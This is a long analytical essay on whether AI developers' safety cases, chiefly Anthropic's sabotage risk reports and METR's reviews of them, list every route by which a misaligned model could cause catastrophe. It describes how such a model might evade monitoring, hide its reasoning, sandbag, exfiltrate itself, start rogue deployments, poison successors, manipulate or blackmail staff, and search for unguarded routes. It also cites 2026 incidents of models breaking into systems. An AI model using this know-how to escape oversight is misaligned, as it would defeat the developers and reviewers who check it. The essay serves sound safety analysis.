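| Poor at hiding complex plans | Those that need a lot of planning under observation | Those that need little planning, or take place where nobody is looking |
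| No stable dangerous goals | Those that need bad behaviour in many conversations | Those that need it once |

A simple act that does great harm the first time would escape all three claims.

If nobody at Anthropic had thought of leaks, the three general claims would have been the same and would have offered little protection against them. Nobody would have run the separate test that gave Opus 4 a chance to leak evidence of wrongdoing, either. So the general evidence could easily have missed at least one of the nine pathways.

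Anthropic can reply that it claimed only to address severe risks, and that it considered leaks the pathway furthest from catastrophe. This is fair, but it also assumes that no simple act by the model could do severe harm. That assumption was plausible for Opus 4, but it becomes less plausible as companies let their models change more systems without human approval.

In the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that its general claims were not sufficient on their own even for the nine most salient pathways, so it also analysed each of those individually. An unlisted pathway is covered only by the general claims, so Anthropic should be less confident about it.

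More specific evidence applies to an unlisted pathway only if that pathway meets the same obstacle. Security around the model weights helps against any pathway that involves moving the weights, but no others. Monitoring is harder to judge because its grade varied across the listed pathways, and an unlisted pathway could resemble any of them.

In Anthropic's subversion strategy evaluation, a model has to commit an obvious act of sabotage rarely enough to avoid spot checks, but often enough that at least one act is likely. Under standard instructions, Opus 4 did extremely badly in the conditions Anthropic considered closest to real use with occasional monitoring. It was somewhat competent when monitored work differed from unmonitored work in an obvious, foreseeable way. The poor result is therefore good evidence about routes where the model can't predict whether it is being monitored, but weaker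 evidence about routes where it can.

The idea of a representative list is a little misleading. A pollster can generalise from a sample because its members are chosen at random. Anthropic's staff listed the routes they thought of, and a route they missed may well differ from the others in a way that matters.

Still, general evidence is the only kind in the pilot report that provides much information about unlisted routes, though doubt about that evidence limits how far it can lower the risk. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its model can't carry out secret plans. If the developer is right, the chance of catastrophe by an unlisted route is 0.01%, and if it is wrong, the chance is 2%. The overall chance is then about 0.11% (0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%), and over nine-tenths of that comes from the chance that the developer is wrong. More work on the listed pathways wouldn't reduce this risk.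 The same mistake would also make many of the listed pathways more dangerous at once.

Anthropic therefore asked, for each general claim, whether a deceptive model could have produced the evidence, and thought this very unlikely. For example, Opus 4 might have been faking its unreliability, but Anthropic had trained it heavily to be reliable, and a model that makes mistakes gets less use and fewer permissions. Its reliability also fitted a gradual trend across models. Deception could explain that trend only if models had gone quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and pretending otherwise.

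By the time Anthropic finalised the report, it had decided that the safety case covered Opus 4.1 but not two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### Eight claims in August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic started from the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 and Model 2, and divided it into three parts:

Expected harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other route + harm from engineered misalignment

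The first two parts concern misalignment that arises naturally. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI model causes on purpose. Anthropic made eight claims, which are shortened here:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. Known misalignment causes little expected harm.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. Unknown misalignment that is severe but depends on context causes little expected harm.
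5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. "Threat modeling is sufficient."
8. The risk from engineered misalignment is low.

The first six claims support a low estimate for the eight pathways, Claim 7 deals with all other routes, and Claim 8 deals with engineered misalignment. Harm by an unlisted route, the term U in the earlier inequality, now has its own claim. This improves on the pilot report because a reviewer can grade the evidence for Claim 7 separately.

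The evidence that the list is complete is thin. In outline, Anthropic argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. It also argues that each pathway is unlikely or that it would detect or stop it before it caused harm, but this doesn't support any claim about pathways missing from the list.

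A careful search that finds no more attack paths is some evidence that the list is missing few of them, especially when the people searching know the company's systems well. The strength of this evidence depends on who searched, for how long, and whether any of them were trying to show that the list was incomplete.

Claim 7 takes up about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1 and twelve for Claim 3. The individual assessments of the eight pathways also take about two pages, whereas Anthropic's 2025 assessments of nine pathways took fourteen. A good argument can be short, but Anthropic's section on limitations also has no heading for a missing pathway. It has headings for covert capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, and misalignment that is hard to find because it depends on context.

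The safety argument also depends on Claim 7 more than the claim's length suggests. In 2025, the claim about dangerous goals applied to any dangerous goal. Anthropic now defines "severe" misalignment by its eight listed pathways, so Claims 3 and 4 could both be true of a model whose aims led to catastrophe by a route not on the list.

Claim 1 has no such restriction, and it is the most important of the eight. "Covert capabilities" is Anthropic's term for a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and control it. Several of the other claims rely on Anthropic having looked for bad behaviour and not found it, which is only reassuring if the model couldn't have hidden it.

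Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has bad aims, and that its checks never flag a harmless model. If the checks would catch a model with bad aims 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.3%. If such a model could hide its aims well enough to be caught only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

Part of Claim 5 could also apply to unlisted routes. For most reversible harms from use within the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, that many of these would take place where Anthropic monitors the model, that Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and that Anthropic would then probably prevent the harm. If each of these four steps held 90% of the time, given the steps before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. The argument works for an unlisted route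 if that route also needs repeated attempts and passes through something Anthropic monitors, but not for a single irreversible act.

For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it would be hard to build a capable hidden flaw into a model unnoticed, and that people have little reason to engineer a catastrophe that would hurt them too. Anthropic also counts AI models among those that might build in such a flaw, and the argument from self-interest is less convincing for them than for people. To rule out a model that corrupts its successor on purpose, Anthropic must rely instead on its evidence about the earlier model's aims and abilities.

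Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review might catch mistakes, but a favourable one is no evidence that the model is safe, because a misaligned model would also have reason to write one.

### What METR accepted and disputed

The list's clearest outside endorsement is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR graded each of Anthropic's claims separately, including the claim that overall risk is low because each of the nine pathways is low-risk. It agreed with that claim and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it "sufficient", meaning it found at most minor problems.

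METR also agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. For targeted sabotage and poisoned training data, it found significant gaps in the information, though none serious enough to affect the conclusion.

METR had more doubts about the general claims. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that the model had no stable dangerous goals. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a significant amount of what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down. Anthropic had monitored the model's written reasoning in some form in all three of its tests of sabotage ability. It had also disclosed that training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in that reasoning.

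METR thought the claim about hidden reasoning did not apply to simple thoughts, such as "this is probably a test", and that Anthropic might therefore be overconfident about the model's propensities and its own monitoring. Leaks exposed the same weakness. METR still considered significant hidden misalignment unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's own limits.

The two also disagreed about whether a model would gain anything by pretending to be weak. Anthropic thought the model would mostly lose opportunities. METR answered that a model might want to mislead researchers about the long-term trend while it waited for a more powerful successor or a better moment. METR added that training a model to be reliable at short tasks might not stop it from deliberately failing at long ones, and that Anthropic hadn't said enough about the training to settle the question.

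Anthropic changed the report in response to many of METR's criticisms. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice because the text changed between reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, and a second review covers a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. In the second, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the March version, and promised another review if any changes affected its opinions.

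According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR generally agreed that the risk was low, but worried that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. Both worries concern evidence that Anthropic used for all eight pathways, so adding a ninth pathway wouldn't resolve them.

The review of the August 2026 argument had a much narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the publication process. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,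 wrote in a section heading that METR questioned the method but affirmed that risk was low.

METR had far more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the same report. Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

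| Date of review | Subject | What METR had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1, nine pathways | Full report, internal documents, written answers and interviews |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6, eight pathways | Full report and other materials |
| October 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, eight pathways | Anthropic's internal report only |
| November 2026 | Automated research, same report | Private version of the report and extensive other data |

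The October 2026 review covered the most capable models whose pathways METR had reviewed, and Anthropic had just raised its own rating of the risk, yet this review had the least evidence behind it. Someone who reads only the document can check whether the conclusions follow from what Anthropic wrote, but not whether the monitoring works as described or whether staff left out a pathway they know of. The Nimrod's safety case described a fire suppression system that wasn't there, and someone had to look at the aircraft to find that out.

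### Redactions

Anthropic removes text from its public reports if the text would help people misuse a model, or if it is commercially sensitive and the benefit to the public is too small to justify releasing it. Its technical employees can read the sabotage reports in full. Anthropic said it would ask all internal and external reviewers of the Opus 4.6 report whether the redactions were appropriate.

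In 2025, METR thought Anthropic's redactions were acceptable. They were fairly small and covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic marked each redaction in place, so readers could tell that the rest of the text was intact. METR found that only two mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had withheld.

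Reviewers also depend on information that isn't in the report. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and published the questions but could not publish the answers. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, asked about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or anything it relied on.

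Public readers got much less in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

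That assessment bears on one of the pathways, diffuse sandbagging, though it wasn't a review of them. Anthropic had counted its limited dependence on AI for safety research as part of its defence against diffuse sandbagging. A measure of how much AI speeds up the company's research would help outsiders judge how much of that defence is left.

Redaction doesn't always hinder a review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, it reported no redactions that were important to its conclusions. METR also checked a list differently, comparing four companies on one route instead of reading one company's account of eight routes.

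A statement about redactions doesn't cover anything the developer never wrote down. thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Only someone with access to the company as well as the document can check whether that is true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began to offer that kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access", to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but it gave up the veto it had held over the lightweight review.

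OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

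These questions are about the evidence that Anthropic's argument uses for every route, so an answer would help even with a route missing from a developer's list. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Reviewing their scope comes closer to checking a list, because it can reveal a kind of behaviour that nobody is testing for.

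Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for such access in September. It pointed out that outside testers usually got a model shortly before its public release, by which time the model might already have started a rogue deployment or poisoned its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and outsiders can't learn about those procedures by testing the model alone.

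Preparing material for outside reviewers can reveal incidents a developer missed, even before the reviewers read it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. While assembling material for METR in August, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

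Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and credits OpenAI for running the pilot voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

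Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes a comparison by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, between embedded evaluators and the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

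The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. The point about independence is less clear. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, including its view that the models might have crossed the early warning threshold, but it has agreed every time that catastrophic risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen to the arrangement if METR concluded that the risk was high and Anthropic wanted to go ahead anyway.

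### How much of the list to publish

A reviewer would like a list that names the systems involved, the safeguards on each and the places where those safeguards are weak. Publishing such a list would help human intruders attack the company, and later models might learn from it in training. Anthropic's public lists avoid most of this danger by describing only broad pathways.

Anyone can read the eight headings and suggest a missing route, and thezvi and Redwood Research found such gaps without inside access. But the headings don't give enough detail to tell whether a given safeguard works. The public can therefore help check the claim that the list covers the routes that matter, but has to rely on people inside the company, or people it lets in, to check the claim that something blocks each route.

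The developer chooses its outside evaluators and controls much of what they may publish, and some of its reasons for secrecy are commercial. It therefore helps if evaluators can describe the restrictions on their work, even when they can't describe what they found. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and made it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Readers can then at least find out which parts of the company no outsider has examined.

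## How complete can a list of paths be?

When a developer claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, it may be claiming any of several things. A list of attack paths can be complete in three senses:

- Complete for a model of the system: the list contains every path that follows from a written description of the system and of the steps an attacker can take.
- Complete for the real system: it contains every path that exists, including those that depend on something nobody wrote down.
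- Complete for appreciable risk: it may leave paths out, but the missing ones add little to the total risk.

A computer can provably list every attack path in a formal description of a system, as the model checker of Sheyner and colleagues did. Adding detail to the description doesn't extend the proof to the real system, because showing that the description left nothing out would require another complete account of the real system to compare it with.

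A safety case doesn't need to list every path in the real system, because a path that would succeed once in a billion years makes no difference to the decision. It does need to cover all appreciable risk, though, so the developer must also assess the danger from paths it hasn't thought of.

### Counting unknown flaws

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. An ordinary attack graph can't include such flaws because it contains only flaws that someone has entered. In *k-Zero Day Safety* (2014), Wang, Jajodia and colleagues proposed counting how many zero-day vulnerabilities an attacker would need.

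Their example has an attacker on the internet and two machines behind a firewall. Machine 1 runs a web server and a remote login service, and machine 2 runs only the login service. The firewall blocks outside connections to machine 2, and the owner wants to stop the attacker from gaining full control of that machine. None of the software has a known flaw, so an attack graph shows no way in.

Wang and colleagues then suppose that any service the attacker can reach over the network might have an unknown flaw. This gives the attacker three ways to reach machine 2:

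- Use a flaw in the web server to take over machine 1, then a flaw in the login service to take over machine 2. This needs two different flaws.
- Use a flaw in the login service on machine 1, then use the same flaw again on machine 2. This needs one.
- Use a flaw in the firewall to get past it, then a flaw in the login service on machine 2. This needs two.

The network's score, k, is the smallest of these numbers:

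k = the fewest different unknown flaws in any attack that reaches the target

Here k is 1. If the owner adds a filter to machine 1 so that only approved addresses can use its login service, an attacker must find a flaw in the filter before using the login flaw there. Every attack then needs two flaws, so k rises to 2. In an ordinary attack graph, the network would have looked equally secure with or without the filter.

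A network that is safe from known flaws has a k of at least 1, so the score extends the older analysis. MulVAL could already test a network against a flaw in any one program or pair of programs. The newer method turns this idea into a measure for comparing defences. Owners can try to raise k by switching off services, or by running different software on different machines so that one flaw doesn't open both, but neither change is certain to work. Finding the exact k is generally hard for large networks, though a program can check fairly quickly whether an attacker would need at least some small number of flaws, such as three.

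This addresses part of the problem because it covers flaws that nobody can describe, but only in services and connections that someone has described. If a forgotten machine also connects to the network, k may be too high, and the calculation will not show the error.

The score also doesn't measure how hard the flaws are to find. Wang and colleagues avoid assigning probabilities because they assume that nobody can measure which unknown flaws are likely to exist, but they note that a defender needs a larger k when more unknown flaws are available to attackers. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given program, independently of the others, an attack that needs two flaws succeeds 0.01% of the time. An attacker with a 30% chance per program would succeed 9% of the time, and the owner would have to make the attack depend on eight different flaws to bring the risk below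 0.01%. A network that was safe enough against human intruders may therefore not be safe enough against a model with advanced hacking abilities, even if k hasn't changed.

### Dividing the possibilities by definition

Another way to leave nothing out is to divide the possibilities into those that have some feature and those that don't. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* divides catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. A catastrophe here means the final harm, such as a model seizing power, so an escape from the data centre doesn't count as one by itself.

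A developer can then make its safety case in two parts:

1. While the safety measures are in place, the model will not directly cause a catastrophe.
2. While the safety measures are in place, no rogue deployment will begin.

A catastrophe either happens with the safety measures in place throughout or happens after some copy of the model has escaped them (a rogue deployment). If a safety case shows that neither can happen, it rules out catastrophe without having to list every kind. Redwood Research further divides rogue deployments into those on the company's own computers and those elsewhere, which also covers every possibility.

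The division also helps organise the work. People often assign the claim about direct harm to safety staff and the claim about rogue deployments to security staff. Redwood Research thinks safety staff should be responsible for both, since a scheming model's best strategy may well begin with a rogue deployment. It expects that causing a catastrophe would take either very many actions or a few far beyond human ability, while starting a rogue deployment could be quite simple. If so, developers would have many chances to catch a model that remains under their safety measures, but perhaps only a few to stop one from escaping them. Redwood Research accepts that this argument would fail if a model could do catastrophic damage in a few ordinary actions.

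But the division doesn't show how a rogue deployment might begin. To support the claim that none will, the developer has to list the ways a copy of the model could start running without the safety measures, and that list can have gaps like any other. Anthropic's formula of August 2026 has a similar limitation. It is complete because it includes a term for harm by any route other than the eight pathways, but somebody still has to estimate the size of that term.

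### Out of sight, out of mind

People seem to be bad at making that kind of estimate. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) removed large branches from a fault tree and tested whether people noticed. The chapter *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

The tree showed reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw this version, and others saw one with three of the six named branches missing. Both groups were warned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. Each person then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

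Anyone who allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". The correct figure in the table is therefore the total share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and "all other problems".

| Who took part | Branches removed | Number of people | Share given to "all other problems" | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
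| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the first shortened tree should have added 39 percentage points to "all other problems", but they added only about 6. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. Omitting causes can therefore lower a reader's estimate of the total risk as well as shift the estimate toward the causes still listed.

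The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students with the same tree moved about a sixth. But only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree, and they still gave the missing causes far too little weight in a subject they knew well.

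Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. This is a reason to be careful with the number of headings in a list like Anthropic's. Self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment might get less total attention under one heading than under two, though the danger would be the same.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations for the effect: availability (how easily the missing causes come to mind), ambiguity and credibility. If availability matters, a reviewer would benefit from writing down some attack paths before reading the developer's list.

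The experiment measured how people read a list that someone else had shortened, not how much people leave out when they write their own.

### Two-thirds of the threats missing

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen did measure that in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. They studied STRIDE, a method for finding threats to a software system, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst diagrams how data moves through the system, works out which kinds of threat apply to each part, and then looks through a catalogue of threat trees for specific ones.

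The 57 participants were final-year master's students in computer science. They worked in 14 teams over three years of a university course, and analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then compared their list with the teams' reports. In the third year, only one expert reviewed the reports.

In the first two years, the ten teams spent an average of about 25 hours each on the work. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but it found only 36% of those that applied. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security measures, and they found 31%.

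Teams varied widely around the averages. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that worked longer didn't reliably find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. A team's confidence in its list may therefore be poor evidence that the list is complete.

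Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training in the method than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had at most two hours. Anthropic's staff also know their own systems far better than the students knew the newspaper's systems.

In another respect, the study makes the lists look more complete than they were, because it counted a threat as missing only if the threat was in STRIDE's own catalogue. It left out any threat that neither the catalogue nor the experts had considered. The students missed about two-thirds of the applicable threats even with the catalogue in front of them, and no catalogue of comparable age and detail exists for misaligned models.

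In the two categories with the most omissions, Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. The teams seemed overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. Different teams can then make up for each other's omissions by combining their lists. If each team independently misses 64% of the threats, the combined list from four teams would miss only about 17%. Combining lists would not recover a threat that every team overlooks for the same reason, such as one missing from the catalogue.

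Slovic and colleagues give examples of what whole groups of experts have overlooked. Some failed to consider how operators might make an accident worse. Others were slow to notice cumulative harm, such as the effects of acid rain, or didn't expect one event to disable several safeguards at once. These are only anecdotes, but they resemble the attack paths that are hardest to draw as a tree, such as sandbagging spread over many tasks.

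### The Lewis committee

In the 1970s, the nuclear industry had to decide what to do about such omissions. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a serious accident at an American nuclear power plant. An event tree starts from an initial failure and follows what could happen next. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the US nuclear regulator, describes a three-year, $3 million project led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and government official Saul Levine. Some officials hoped the project would prove that reactors were safe. The study's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the calculations justified.

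After heavy criticism of the study, the regulator set up an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the study's method but not of how it had presented its results. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty.

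Lewis and colleagues wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building such trees. They didn't regard this as a fatal objection. In their view, the test is whether the analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. Any result remains open to revision and to doubt about what is missing.

They also counted an omission as small if it changed the overall risk by less than a factor of two. In terms of the earlier inequality, the unlisted routes together would have to add less risk than the listed ones combined. This standard is generous, and it allows evidence to count against a claim of completeness.

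The committee distinguished two ways the study could have failed. The analysts might have lacked the engineering insight to think of an important accident, or they might have thought of it and stopped calculating too soon. Rough estimates can help with the second problem, because analysts can add up the sequences they set aside, but they can't do this for accidents nobody thought of. The study team had made such an estimate and reported that the total was small. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that result but hadn't checked it.

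The committee turned to experience for those. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled its risk estimate. Reactors had also run for a total of several hundred reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the study had missed something important, early signs might have begun to appear, but the committee knew of none, except possibly a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

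Some members concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence about a system as complex as a nuclear plant. The committee as a whole was unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

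The accident at Three Mile Island followed about six months later, in March 1979. Coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem. The Reactor Safety Study had already identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. The accident therefore doesn't prove that the study's list was incomplete. As with the Nimrod, the failure was largely in what people did about a danger they had already identified.

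The regulator later made a much larger check against experience, described in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. For a 1982 report, the regulator screened 19,400 reports of events at nuclear plants between 1969 and 1979. It examined 529 of them in detail and classed 169 as accident precursors, 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second. A review like this doesn't depend on what the original analysts thought of, and it can reveal a dangerous sequence before that sequence causes a disaster.

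### An adversary that searches for omissions

The committee's answer works for accidents because a failure doesn't become more likely when engineers leave it out of a fault tree. If analysts list 95 of 100 equally likely ways for an accident to happen, they miss 5% of the risk, which is well within the committee's factor of two.

A misaligned model might deliberately look for the other five. Suppose the developer has blocked the 95 listed routes so well that an attempt by any of them succeeds only 0.1% of the time, while an attempt by an unlisted route succeeds half the time. If the model prefers an unlisted route whenever it can find one, and makes a single attempt, then:

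P(success) = P(finds an unlisted route) × 50% + P(doesn't find one) × 0.1%

If the model has a 1% chance of finding an unlisted route, it succeeds about 0.6% of the time, which is six times the risk from the listed routes. If it has a 50% chance, it succeeds about 25% of the time. The list is 95% complete in both cases, but the risk depends almost entirely on how well the model can search for unlisted routes.

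Blocking the listed routes also gives the model more reason to look for unlisted ones. Omissions matter more as defences improve, because unlisted routes can account for a growing share of the risk even as the total falls.

The model may also have no bad aims. If there is only a 1% chance that it would attempt such harm, the 25% above falls to about 0.25%, which still exceeds the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable limit. The 1% estimate also relies on evidence about the model's aims, and the list was supposed to help when that evidence was weak.

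Besides the advantages that Clymer and colleagues saw for a red team, a developer can search openly, while a misaligned model may have to avoid attracting attention. If the model had to probe 20 places to find an unlisted path, and each probe had an independent 10% chance of being detected, it would go undetected only about 12% of the time.

But much of the search may not involve any suspicious action. A model that reviews the company's code or maintains its monitoring software learns where the gaps are by doing its job, and it can then think about them without taking any further action. The model also needs only one route, whereas the developer has to find every route likely to work.

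Developers can also use models to look for missing paths. If the model under suspicion does the search, though, its failure to find new ones proves little, just as its favourable review of itself would. Using a weaker model that the developer trusts more reduces this problem, but that model may miss paths that the stronger one could find.

The committee's answer can therefore hold against an adversary, but how well it holds depends on the adversary's ability. If skilled people and capable models search hard for a missing route and find none, a model of similar ability is less likely to find one either. The same search is weaker evidence about a more capable successor. Unlike a list of reactor accidents, a list of attack paths can become inadequate because a more capable model appears, even if the system it describes hasn't changed.

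The general limits behind Anthropic's representativeness argument, and safeguards at steps that many routes share, still reduce the risk from unlisted routes. But a capable adversary would look for a route that avoids them.

### Manipulation as a later addition

Early AI safety cases gave little separate attention to the people who work alongside a model. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argued that others had neglected the danger of a misaligned model manipulating a developer's employees, and that safety cases for internal deployment should have a separate part about it.

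By a manipulation attack, they mean an attempt to influence employees' decisions in a way that benefits the misaligned model and harms the employees or the company. They divide the methods into three categories:

- Incentives, which include both rewards and threats.
- Persuasion, which may use apparently good reasons or exploit emotions and biases.
- Deception, which may use false statements or leave out important facts.

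An attack can combine several paths. It might involve one employee and one decision, or slowly change how a whole team thinks about safety. Technical safeguards may not stop it, because an employee with the right permissions can do things that the model can't.

Dassanayake and colleagues adapt the safety arguments of Clymer and colleagues to this danger. An inability argument would rest on tests of the model's ability to manipulate people, or on evidence that it lacks something it would need to do so, such as an understanding of other people's beliefs. A control argument would rely on detecting attempts, limiting how information passes between the model and employees, and making employees and technical defences harder to exploit. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods largely insufficient for a trustworthiness argument.

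In July 2025, they thought existing models probably couldn't carry out advanced manipulation attacks, so developers could still rely on that inability. They expected this to change as models improved, and cited a test in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. The test gives evidence about whether a model would try blackmail but doesn't show whether it would succeed against a real employee.

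Whether earlier lists really omitted manipulation depends on whether they listed outcomes or ways of reaching them. Anthropic's pathways are mostly outcomes, such as self-exfiltration, and manipulation is a way to bring about several of them. A list could therefore include every important outcome and still omit an important way of reaching them. For example, a developer that checked only technical barriers against self-exfiltration might rate that pathway as well defended without considering whether the model could persuade an employee to move the weights.

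The missing branch was already familiar in security. Schneier's 1999 attack tree for a safe included threats and bribes, and security specialists have long regarded people as a weak point. Finding the branch required only asking about an AI model what specialists already asked about human intruders, not an unusually inventive model.

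## Did the incidents of 2026 follow routes that had been listed?

In 2026, AI models under test or in limited internal use broke into outside organisations' systems, tried to deceive strangers and got around restrictions that their developers had set. These incidents are a partial but useful test of the published lists, because nobody picked them to match a list. But most came to light because a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't have. A model that sandbagged or slightly poisoned a dataset would not be noticed that way, so the lack of known cases is little evidence that those pathways are unlikely.

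### Three cases at OpenAI

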